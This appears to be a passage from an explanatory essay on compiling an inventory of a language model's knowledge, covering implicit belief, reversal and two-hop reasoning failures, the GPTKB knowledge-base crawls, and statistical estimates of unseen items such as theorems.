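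The philosopher Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. On this view, the mathematical part of the inventory would have only one entry, because mathematical truths are true in every possible world. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" would have the same content, and anyone who believed one would believe the other. Stalnaker tries to avoid this by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, but few philosophers have followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

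### Knowing nothing until someone asks

The opposite rule, that only what is already stored counts as known, excludes too much. Hardly anyone has thought about whether a particular house is smaller than the Moon, so under this rule almost nobody would know that it is until someone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. Most people believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, and so on without end, but they can't have stored a separate belief for every number.

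*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) handles this by separating two kinds of belief. An agent has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes everything that follows from the explicit beliefs. This is a useful way to label two lists, but the implicit list still includes every distant theorem. Awareness logic, a related approach, counts an implicit belief as explicit only if the agent is also aware of the proposition. That is hard to apply to a language model, because a question about the house and the Moon presents the model with both, and before the question there is no obvious list of what it is aware of.

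Another option is to count only what someone could derive easily. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. You had presumably never considered this, but you would have agreed at once. Researchers call such a belief tacit. The weakness of using this rule for an inventory is that ease is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what someone tacitly believes and what she could work out with some effort.

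Robert Audi, in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), argued that many supposed tacit beliefs are only dispositions to believe. A woman who isn't thinking about her birthday still believes that it is in May. This is a dispositional belief, which she already has and can recall. If she has never considered whether a particular house is smaller than the Moon, she has only a disposition to believe that it is, and she forms the belief when the question comes up. By this standard, a model that has stored 1,000 birth years would have 1,000 beliefs and a disposition to form 499,500 more, one comparing each pair of birth years.

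Audi's distinction depends on whether something is already stored, so it suits the representational account of belief. The distinction is hard to test from outside because recalling a fact and quickly working it out can produce the same answer.

Some beliefs may be neither stored nor derivable from anything stored. Philosophers discuss a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its instructions contain no such rule and don't obviously imply one. The habit results from many specific strategies working together. If a model had habits of this kind, a list of its stored facts and all their consequences would omit them.

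### The cost of drawing conclusions

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) criticized philosophers for accepting a highly idealized picture of rational agents. He argued that an agent can have beliefs without being perfect at deduction, but must meet some minimal standard of rationality. We could hardly explain anyone's actions by her beliefs if she never drew any conclusions from them.

The standard has to be low, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose we want to check whether 100 short statements about yes-or-no facts can all be true together. If they involve 100 separate facts, a table of every combination has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a trillion rows per second would need 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. Better methods are often much faster, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. An agent with thousands of beliefs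 therefore can't even make sure they are consistent, let alone draw every conclusion from them.

So a sensible rule would include some consequences and leave out others. Which ones a language model can reach is a question for experiments.

### Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, use the question of whether Biden was born in an odd year to distinguish possible reasons for a wrong answer. Biden was born in 1942, so the answer is no. A model that gets it wrong may not know his birth year, may not understand "odd", or may know both that he was born in 1942 and that 1942 is even but fail to combine the two facts.

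A right answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have derived it or may have seen the same question in training, perhaps worded as whether Biden's birth year is divisible by two. It could also have guessed, with a one-in-two chance of being right.

Asking about the parts separately and repeating the test for many people can rule out some of these explanations. The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the correct birth date for 99% of 4,779 celebrities. But when asked for a short yes or no on whether each person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time, wrong 48.5% of the time, and otherwise said it didn't know. Ignorance of the dates can't explain so many errors, and GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly when it wrote out the date first.

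GPT-4 did better at saying which of two celebrities was born first. It was right for 81.6% of all pairs, but for only 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that the training data contained more examples of some comparisons than of others. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 used a rough idea of when each person lived instead of the exact dates, which it could state almost perfectly. A rough idea is enough to put a medieval king before a film star, but it doesn't help with two people born three years apart.

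The difficulty seems specific to facts that a model has to recall. GPT-4 could tell whether two numbers from 1 to 12 had an even sum without writing it down, so it could do a hidden step of calculation when the prompt contained the numbers.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in a shorter version of *Physics of Language Models*, show individual examples in which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed in this way in October 2024. They report that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 failed on the same examples. A few examples aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, and all these models are well behind those of 2026.

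### A hundred thousand invented people

Nobody can search all of GPT-4's training data, so nobody can be sure which questions it included. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained their own small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about others. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test, but no questions about them.

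Even simple recall depended on how the training text presented the facts. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, fine-tuned models answered 9.7% of direct questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly.

For the harder questions, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that could already state almost everyone's birth date and 98% of the majors. Some questions were about birth months, and others were about how "lucky" a person's major was, based on arbitrary scores from 0 to 99 that the researchers gave to 100 majors. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people. The last column shows the results when the model wrote down the relevant months or majors before answering.

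| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was her birth month later in the year than his? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is her major luckier than his? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is her major luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

This experiment separates the explanations that the Biden question leaves open. The models knew the majors and had not seen the test questions. A model that had learned to answer both directly and after writing the majors was right 99.6% of the time when it wrote the majors first, so it must have learned the luckiness scale. But it was right only 55.0% of the time when it had to answer directly. The remaining explanation is that it could not combine the facts without writing them down.

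Training models to recall the facts first didn't help either. Models fine-tuned to state people's majors scored 53.5% on direct comparisons, compared with 53.9% for models without this training.

When the models wrote the facts first, most of their mistakes came from recalling the wrong fact. For example, after training on questions about 10,000 people, a model wrote the right birth month 91.0% of the time. If it had reasoned perfectly from the right month and guessed from a wrong one, it would have correctly answered 95.5% of the questions about whether the month was even (91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5), compared with the 94.2% it actually answered correctly.

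Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can't efficiently use stored facts without written reasoning. The models did eventually learn to sort months into odd and even without writing anything, but they needed far more examples than one would expect for a rule that covers 12 months. With 10,000 people in the training questions, they were still only 75.9% accurate. With 100 majors to compare, even 2.5 million examples left a larger model barely better than chance.

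It isn't clear how far this applies to commercial models, which are much larger and learn from far more varied text. Adding meaningless dots before the answer made no noticeable difference in these experiments, but Gekhman and colleagues found that repeating "Let me think." raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on factual questions by several points.

Some of the failures involved hardly any inference. A model might correctly give someone's birth date as October 2, 1996, but fail when asked only for the year. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the training text always gave the month and day first, so the model needed to produce them before it could give the year. A database that contains a birth date also contains the birth year, but anyone making an inventory of what these models know would have to test the two separately.

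### Facts learned in one direction

If Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. A database can answer questions in both directions from a single record. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts like this one and found that models taught a fact in one direction could not state it in the other. The models were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

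Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same thing with their invented people. The models almost never produced even a person's first name when given all six of that person's details. Rewording and shuffling the biographies did not help as long as the name came first. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the details before the name.

The training objective may explain this. Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. From a sentence that starts with a name, the model therefore learns to continue from the name to the date, and nothing in the objective directly rewards going from the date to the name. If this explanation is right, longer texts should also be hard to recite backwards. GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the previous sentence 0.8% of the time. With common four-character Chinese idioms,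 it filled in a missing last character 90.6% of the time and a missing first character 17.6% of the time.

Allen-Zhu and Li's unqualified claim that language models can't search their knowledge in reverse is too strong for a model trained on the web, where many facts appear in both orders. GPT-4 named 42% of the celebrities in one test from their birth date, birthplace and occupation, although it could give the birth date from the name for 99%.

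Written reasoning sometimes lets a model reach a fact it can't recall directly. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This worked because Bible texts on the internet print numbers both before and after verses, so the model had learned the connection between verse and number in both directions. The same method wouldn't lead a model from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son, Tom Cruise, because no such numbers connect them.

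Evidence on more recent models is less specific. Calderon and colleagues used a test for knowing a fact that included questions in both directions. They found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro often failed the test without reasoning and did better with reasoning. The failures could be in either direction, so they don't measure the size of the reversal problem, but an inventory based on questions in only one direction might overestimate what these models know.

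### Two facts in one answer

Many questions require using one fact to find another. To say who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born, someone needs his birth year, 1994, and the winner that year. Researchers call these two-hop questions. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a model gets such a question wrong when it answers both parts correctly on their own. GPT-3 models did this about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more of the separate facts, but the share they failed to combine did not fall. Prompts that made the models write out and answer the intermediate question reduced that share.

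Web text may contain the answers to some two-hop questions, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the model combined facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled this out by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts that appeared in separate documents. Without written reasoning, the models did no better than chance at combining the facts. The models could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, or when both facts had appeared in one document.

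The 2025 revision of the study, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, qualifies that result. Models could often combine an invented fact with one from their main training without writing out the intermediate steps. A model's failure to combine two newly planted facts is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with knowledge from its main training. Deeb and Roger similarly suspected, in their work on unlearning, that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial than others.

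For the 1,000 composers, this means that a model that can give their birth years may or may not be able to answer "Who was older?" The inventory-maker has to test those answers under stated conditions, including whether the model may write before it answers.

### A fact that no document states

In all of these cases, the model has to derive something when it answers. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can also do this during training. They fine-tuned models on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. Afterwards, a model could say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there, even though it wrote out no reasoning and the prompt contained none of the distances.

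A person with a map and a compass could do the same by drawing circles, because a city's distances from three others normally determine its location. Remarkably, ordinary training to predict text did something equivalent with distances from separate documents.

In other tests in the study, a model could identify whether a coin was biased from records of individual tosses, and could write down the function that connected separate pairs of inputs and outputs. The results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

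The fact that the city is Paris doesn't fit neatly into an inventory that separates stored facts from derived ones. It is derived, because no training text states it, but the model recalls it directly, as it would a stored fact. Someone checking only the model's answers could not tell that the fact was derived, and a search of the training data would find no sentence that explains the answer.

This also limits what a developer can achieve by removing documents. A model could still learn the city from the distances, even if the developer deleted every sentence that names it.

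### Combining skills

Skills, like facts, can be combined in many ways. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from a list of 100. A model that has all 100 might still be unable to use a particular five together, because having each skill does not entail being able to combine them. For example, someone who can juggle and can ride a unicycle may not be able to do both at once.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a reason to expect that models can combine skills in new ways. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, combined more or less at random. Larger models trained on more data make fewer mistakes in predicting text. If a model failed on many combinations of skills, it would make mistakes on all the texts that need them, so a low overall error means that it can handle most combinations. Their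 calculation suggests that a model about ten times larger can handle combinations of twice as many skills equally well.

With enough skills, most of these combinations can't appear in the training text. Seventy-five million combinations are too few to prove this, because 10 trillion tokens would make 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. But 1,000 skills taken five at a time give about 8.25 trillion combinations, over 80 times the number of passages. A model that can handle most of those must be doing something other than repeating what it has seen. The argument depends on its assumptions, though, and skills in real text don't combine at random. For example, legal reasoning appears with formal language far more often than with baby talk.

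Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test called Skill-Mix. The model is given a topic and several skills picked at random from a list, such as using a metaphor or showing self-serving bias, and has to write a few sentences on the topic that display every skill. Other models grade the result, which is convenient but adds the graders' own mistakes. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while most of the other models struggled with fewer.

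GPT-4 is now an old model. The maze game with guards required GPT-6 Astra to combine several skills in a harder task than writing a few sentences, but we can't infer from one game how many other combinations would work.

Nobody will test 75 million combinations one by one. Testing a random sample of 400 would estimate the overall success rate to within about five percentage points, but it would not establish whether the model succeeds at any particular combination outside the sample. The inventory can therefore have a single entry for "any five of these skills" only if that entry records a success rate without listing which combinations fail.

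### Three rules for an inventory

An inventory-maker can leave out derived facts, include those that the model can reach with limited effort, or include everything that follows. For the 1,000 composers, the rules give these lists:

| Rule | What the inventory includes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts only | 1,000 birth years | Leaves out comparisons the model can easily make |
| Facts derivable within a fixed effort | The years, plus the comparisons the model gets right within the limit | Depends on how we set the limit |
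| Full closure | Infinitely many facts | Includes things the model could never work out |

Counting only stored facts gives the shortest list, and it is the natural choice for someone who wants to know what a model learned from particular documents. But the list is a poor predictor of what the model will answer. Whoever compiles it would also have to decide whether to include the unnamed city, which the model recalls but no document states.

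Full closure is precise if the starting facts are consistent. It is useful for working out the most harmful conclusions that could follow from a set of facts, for example when deciding which facts to keep secret. But it doesn't measure whether a model can draw those conclusions. Two models that know the same birth years would have the same inventory even if only one of them could compare two numbers.

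That leaves a limit on effort, which comes closest to how we talk about people. We say that someone knows a house is smaller than the Moon because she could tell us at once, and we don't say that she knows the answer to an unsolved problem because it follows from axioms she learned at school. (Newell accepted closure as an approximation, but nobody has to use it for an inventory.)

The limit should apply to what the model does, such as how many tokens it may write before answering. The number of logical steps would be a poor measure. Many models couldn't reverse a fact from "A is B" to "B is A", which takes one trivial step. Yet a model located a city from its distances to other cities, which takes a long calculation on paper, without writing anything before its answer.

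Errors in stored facts can also lead to errors in the facts derived from them. If the model has the right birth year for 900 of the 1,000 composers, it has both years right for 404,550 pairs, or 81%. It may still get many of the other pairs right, because a birth year that is wrong by two or three years usually leaves the order unchanged. The maker of the inventory has to decide whether a right answer derived from a wrong year counts as knowledge. On most of the philosophical definitions it would not, since the model was right by luck.

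The choice of limit can matter more to the inventory than anything the model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li's 50,000 test people form about 1.25 billion pairs. A model that must answer directly does little better than chance at saying which person in a pair has the luckier major, so none of those comparisons belongs in the inventory. Nearly all of them belong if the model may write down the two majors first, because it then gets 99.6% right.

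## Collecting the items and estimating what was missed

Every test of the 1,000 composers began with a list of their names. To find a model's knowledge beyond such a list, researchers have to get the names from the model itself. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, did this by crawling GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They published the result as GPTKB, about the closest anyone has come to an inventory of a language model. One of them, Simon Razniewski, had concluded with other colleagues in 2021 that nobody can enumerate what a language model stores.

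### The GPTKB crawl

The crawl started from a single name, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a way of organizing knowledge by links between documents. It then repeated four steps:

1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about a name, as triples.
2. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named things, such as people, places or organizations, and which are dates, descriptions or other text.
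3. Add any name that has not come up before to a list.
4. Start again with the names on the list.

The answers about Bush included MIT, where he worked, and Everett, Massachusetts, where he was born. Alan Turing was two links away from Bush, and Kyoto was three. The second step of the procedure was included to keep the crawl on the subject, because early attempts had drifted into translations and other facts about language.

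Hu and colleagues also had to tell the model how much to write, because otherwise the number of facts varied too little between famous and obscure subjects. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. About 860,000 entries have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, so the model seems to have followed the suggested numbers rather literally, and the length of an entry partly reflects the prompt.

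They stopped the crawl after ten rounds. By then they had asked about 5.8 million names and received facts about half of them. For the other half the model returned nothing, as they had instructed it to do for a subject it didn't know. The process took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

The raw result contained many duplicates. It had 788,000 names for relations, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". A program went through these from most to least common and merged each into the more common name closest in meaning, if the two were similar enough. That left 567,000. For people, the program compared only entries with the same birth date, and merged two if their names were similar and 30% of their triples were identical. This can combine "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but rivers have no birth dates, and the Elbe still has five entries under slightly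 different names. Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl on GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The crawl again started from Bush and stopped after ten rounds.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities with at least one triple | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days |
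| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| Relation names before merging | 788,000 | 936,000 |
| Relation names after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 |
| True triples | 31% | 75.5% |
| Plausible triples | 61% | 5.0% |
| False triples | 7% | 19.5% |

The last three rows come from samples of 1,000 triples. For each triple, a program searched the web, and another language model compared the triple with the search results. That model rated a further 1% of GPT-4o-mini's triples as implausible. The check left most of GPT-4o-mini's triples unsettled, and many of those could be false, so GPT-4.1's higher figure for false triples may not mean that it made more false statements. People also checked 100 of GPT-4.1's triples and found 75% correct and 14% wrong.

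### What the crawl leaves out

The crawl follows up only named things, so it has no entries for skills, grammar, or general truths such as "most mammals bear live young". Hu and colleagues say their figures cover only encyclopedic knowledge. Choosing triples as the items had already excluded much of the other kinds of knowledge.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined what the GPT-4.1 crawl had collected. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 60% belonged to the humanities, 24% to the arts, 0.2% to science and 0.0% to mathematics. Yet GPT-4.1 did well on the school mathematics problems that Faghih and colleagues gave it, so the crawl is a poor guide to how the model's abilities divide between subjects. The sample also doesn't rule out mathematical entities in the crawl. If the crawl contained 6,100 of them, or one in every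 thousand entities, a random sample of 1,000 would still include none 37% of the time.

Even for the names it reached, the crawl included only one query each. To test the effect of this, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini the same question about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 of the runs, the model gave about 21 triples per run, with 79 different triples in total. A single run therefore returned roughly a quarter of the triples the question could elicit, although some of the 79 were probably paraphrases of one another.

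Ghosh and colleagues looked for gaps that logic alone can reveal. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true, but only 16% of the spouse triples in the GPT-4.1 crawl appear in both directions. When they asked the model again for 100 of the missing reverse statements, it named the right spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and otherwise made someone up. So asking again would fill few of these gaps. The failures closely resemble those Berglund and colleagues found when they asked models to reverse a fact.

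The inventory also contains items that are not part of the model's knowledge, and a few that the model never generated. Ghosh and colleagues checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. The object was wrong in 32 of these. For example, one triple listed William McKinley as the current representative of a district in Ohio. In nine, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The other nine had odd relations that probably came from the merging. One gives a television series a "method" that is actually its number in a film database. Merging also combined "founder" with "founder of", which reverses the meaning of some triples. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates under another name.

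### When a crawl runs out of names

A crawl ends when a whole round of answers contains no new names. Neither GPTKB crawl got that far, so nobody knew whether a crawl would ever end. Giordano and Razniewski tested this in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) with much smaller crawls, each limited to one topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of German shares. They prompted the model to return nothing for subjects outside the topic.

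Each crawl ran ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, and all 30 runs ended. The television series crawl took 11 rounds on average and produced 163 names. The Babylon crawl took 20 rounds and about three hours, and produced about 1,670 names. Starting from ten different names, some famous and some obscure, made almost no difference to the number of names found.

The language of the prompt greatly affected how long a crawl ran and how many names it collected. Of ten crawls about Babylon in different languages, those in Italian, German and French were still running when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. The Italian crawl kept producing longer versions of names it already had, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". The Turkish crawl ended with only 412 names.

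The model mattered as well. Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, finished in about an hour with fewer than 1,000 names each. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 names and was still running. Its names included made-up Wikidata identifiers and Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter model, got stuck repeating a syllable in the name of a Babylonian king, and each extra syllable counted as a new name.

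Whether a crawl ends therefore depends largely on whether the model invents names. A model with a finite number of weights can generate new text indefinitely, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that Llama 4 Scout knows 440,000 things about Babylon. A crawl of everything would be even harder to finish, because Giordano and Razniewski point out that a single topic on which the model invents freely could keep it going forever. They estimate that a topic should finish within about 20 rounds of the crawl reaching it. Both GPTKB crawls stopped after ten rounds, so a topic as broad as Babylon was probably unfinished in each, even if the crawl reached it in the first round.

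### Names that no answer leads to

A crawl that ends has found every name it can reach from its starting point, but the model's knowledge may include others. Suppose a model correctly names Marta Ruehl's teacher when asked about her, but mentions only his more famous pupils when asked about him. The crawl then can't get from the teacher to Ruehl. If no other answer mentions her, the crawl will miss her, and nothing in the result will show that she is missing.

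Repeat runs show that this happens often. Giordano and Razniewski compared the ten Babylon crawls in pairs, dividing the number of names in both runs by the number in either. The average was 0.33, which means that for two runs of equal size, about half the names in each also appeared, with exactly the same spelling, in the other. They examined 20 names that were in the first run but not the second, and the main reason was that the second run had never reached the entry that led to the name. In other cases, the entry was there but lacked the fact that mentioned the name.

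Entries also varied in length. The entry for King Hammurabi, where all ten runs began, had 14 triples in one run and 40 in another. An entry for the "Celestial Bull" had seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight.

The overlap between two runs gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. If a second Babylon crawl finds half the names from the first, it has presumably found about half of all the names that can be found. With 1,670 names per run, the total would be about 3,340.

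The estimate of 3,340 assumes that every name is equally easy to find, but the overlap between runs was 0.51 for the best-known names and 0.22 for names without a Wikidata entry. Famous names increase the overall overlap, so the estimate may be too low. Differences in spelling raise the estimate, because "Marduk Temple" in one run and "Temple of Marduk" in the other count as two names, each missed by one run. Of 1,060 names that appeared in the first run but not the second, 152 had a very close equivalent in the second. Some names may also be invented, since Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the facts were true.

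Combining several runs can make the results more stable. Giordano and Razniewski's final version of each topic keeps the triples that appear in at least three of the ten runs. But this would drop the Celestial Bull and anything else the model recalls only occasionally. For an inventory meant to be complete, it would be better to keep every triple and record how many runs it appeared in.

### Asking for everything at once

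An inventory would be simpler to collect if a model could list everything it knows about a subject and then stop. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in small models fine-tuned on the diaries of invented people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers then asked a model to recall all of one person's entries in order, and counted the answer as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes.

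The smaller models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or making up extra ones. Larger models trained on enough diaries tended to recall the right number, and they did no worse with eight entries than with one. The task was much easier for them when all of a person's entries were in a single training document.

Prato and colleagues show that training can teach a model to stop at the right place when a topic has clear limits. Their conclusion that large enough models understand how much they know about a topic is a strong reading of this result. The training data included the same question, with its correct answer, for 90% of the diarists, so the models had been trained on this exact task. Every entry also had a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 3", whereas facts about a real composer are scattered over thousands of documents, with no heading to mark where they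 end.

Without such training, general questions produce little useful information. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knows, it replied that it doesn't "know" any individuals, although the GPT-4.1 crawl has entries for 1.2 million people. They also asked whether it knows more Chinese or Canadian entities. It said Chinese, but the crawl contains over three times as many Canadian ones.

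Their third example is less convincing. It is ChatGPT's statement that it would know of more men than women, which they count as false because "female" appears 1.16 times as often as "male" in the crawl. But the crawl gives a gender for only about 22% of people. In the earlier crawl of GPT-4o-mini, "female" appeared nearly twice as often as "male", yet 47% of the first names were male and 37% were female. The model may mention gender more often for women, in which case ChatGPT's statement could have been right.

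### Predicting what has not appeared yet

Statisticians have a more careful way to estimate what a sample missed than marking fish, which uses the number of items that appeared only once or twice. A naturalist who has caught many species exactly once has probably missed many more, while one who has caught every species dozens of times has probably seen nearly all of them. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used this idea to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

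The basic formula, which I. J. Good and George Toulmin worked out for species, takes only a few steps. Suppose an item turns up λ times on average in a sample of a certain size, and that each appearance is independent of the others. The chance that it turns up exactly s times is then e^(−λ) λˢ / s!. The chance that it is missing from one sample but appears in a second sample of the same size is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2! + λ³/3! − …)

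When we multiply out the right-hand side, we get the chance of seeing the item once, minus the chance of seeing it twice, plus the chance of seeing it three times, and so on. Adding this up over all items gives

expected new items = n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …

where n₁ is the number of items that appeared once in the first sample, n₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. We don't need to know λ for any item.

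Suppose we ask a model many times to name composers, and 40 composers appear once in its answers, 15 twice, 6 three times, and none more often. The same number of further answers should then contain about 40 − 15 + 6 = 31 new names.

To predict a further sample t times as large as the first, we multiply the terms by powers of t:

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

For t = 10, the formula gives 400 − 1,500 + 6,000 = 4,900 new composers. If the number of composers who appeared three times had been five instead of six, it would give 3,900. A difference of one composer, which could easily be chance, changes the prediction by 1,000. For t = 100, the formula predicts nearly six million new composers, which is absurd.

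The smoothed estimator reduces the later terms so that they can't dominate the result. It multiplies the term for items seen s times by the probability of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t + 1). With t = 100 and k = 8, each composer seen once adds about 7.65 to the prediction, each one seen twice subtracts about 26.4, and each one seen three times adds about 52.4. The prediction falls from nearly six million to about 225.

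### How many theorems do models know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the smoothed estimator to language models in a method they call KnowSum. They asked nine models for lists of 20 theorems, with instructions to aim for variety and include rare ones, and report using 30,000 queries for each model. They kept the names that matched a page in one of three reference sources, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in a further sample 100 times as large. These are some of their results for names that include the word "theorem":

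| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of the theorems it named came up only rarely. Li and colleagues think this ranking is more plausible, since GPT-4o was trained on more text.

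To test the method, they hid part of their data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was never more than three times as large as the part they used. The estimates in the table extend to a sample 100 times as large, which appears to be too far. For DeepSeek-V3, the method estimates 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, even though the concepts include the theorems. For Mistral 7B, it estimates 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases altogether.

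Checking the names against reference pages removed many invented ones but not every mistake. The answers the method accepted most often from Mistral 7B include "List of Theorems" and "Theorem".

### Why Claude came last

The oddest result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, seems to know 201 theorems, while a Llama model small enough to run on a phone seems to know 1,331. This may be because Li and colleagues collected fewer answers from Claude. They report 30,000 queries for every model, but Claude's most common theorems each appear only about 5,000 times in their results. Each makes up over 5% of Claude's accepted answers, about what we would expect if it were in nearly every list of 20. So they probably had about 5,000 usable lists from Claude.

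However, this doesn't explain the result. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times, so it must have produced close to 30,000 lists, yet its estimated total is only 241.

A better explanation is that Claude and DeepSeek-V3 give nearly the same list every time. Very few theorems then appear only once or twice, so the formula predicts few new ones. That may be correct for the same prompt, and sending it to Claude 100 times as often might produce only 81 new theorems. But a different prompt, such as one asking for theorems in graph theory, could bring out many that the original prompt would almost never produce.

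KnowSum therefore estimates what one prompt would eventually yield from a model under fixed sampling conditions. Li and colleagues found that the estimated total rose when they gave clearer instructions or asked for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, and fell when they made the sampling less random, even though none of these changes affects how many theorems a model has learned.

In another test, they asked each model 1,000 times to describe a job that a language model might dream of having. DeepSeek-V3 came up with seven different jobs, and the estimate for its total was ten. They present this estimate as a measure of how varied the model's answers are, and DeepSeek-V3 has clearly heard of more than ten jobs. The theorem estimates use the same formula on the same kind of data, so they also measure how varied a model's answers are.

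The estimator could still be useful to someone compiling an inventory, as long as they state which prompt their claim of completeness applies to. After crawling the same topic ten times, for example, they could count the names that appeared in only one run, in two runs, and so on, and use those counts to estimate how many more names another ten runs would add. The estimate would cover only names that this kind of crawl can reach.

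### Showing that something is missing

Hu and colleagues accept that a better prompt might have produced more triples, and say that methods like theirs can only give a lower bound on what a model knows. This is right as long as the bound counts only true entries. The check confirmed only 31% of the sample from GPTKB's 101 million triples, or about 31 million if the sample is representative, so the full count is not a lower bound on GPT-4o-mini's knowledge.

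There is no matching upper bound. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, pointed out that sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If a model states an obscure birthplace correctly and consistently, we have good evidence that it learned the fact. If it doesn't, the cause may be the wording of the prompt, the number of samples, a refusal or a missing link in a crawl. *Inside-Out* found that a probe ranked some correct answers first even though the model never produced them in 1,000 attempts.

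Repeated failures do limit how common an answer can be under the conditions of the test, since one that never appears in 1,000 attempts is probably rare. A list of these limits would be accurate and useful, but each applies only to that question, asked in that way.

To show that a model lacks a fact altogether, we need evidence about where its knowledge could have come from. Deeb and Roger could be sure that one of their models did not know the birth years of people they had invented, because they had never trained it on those years. No model can know the result of a coin toss that took place after its training ended, although it will guess correctly about half the time.

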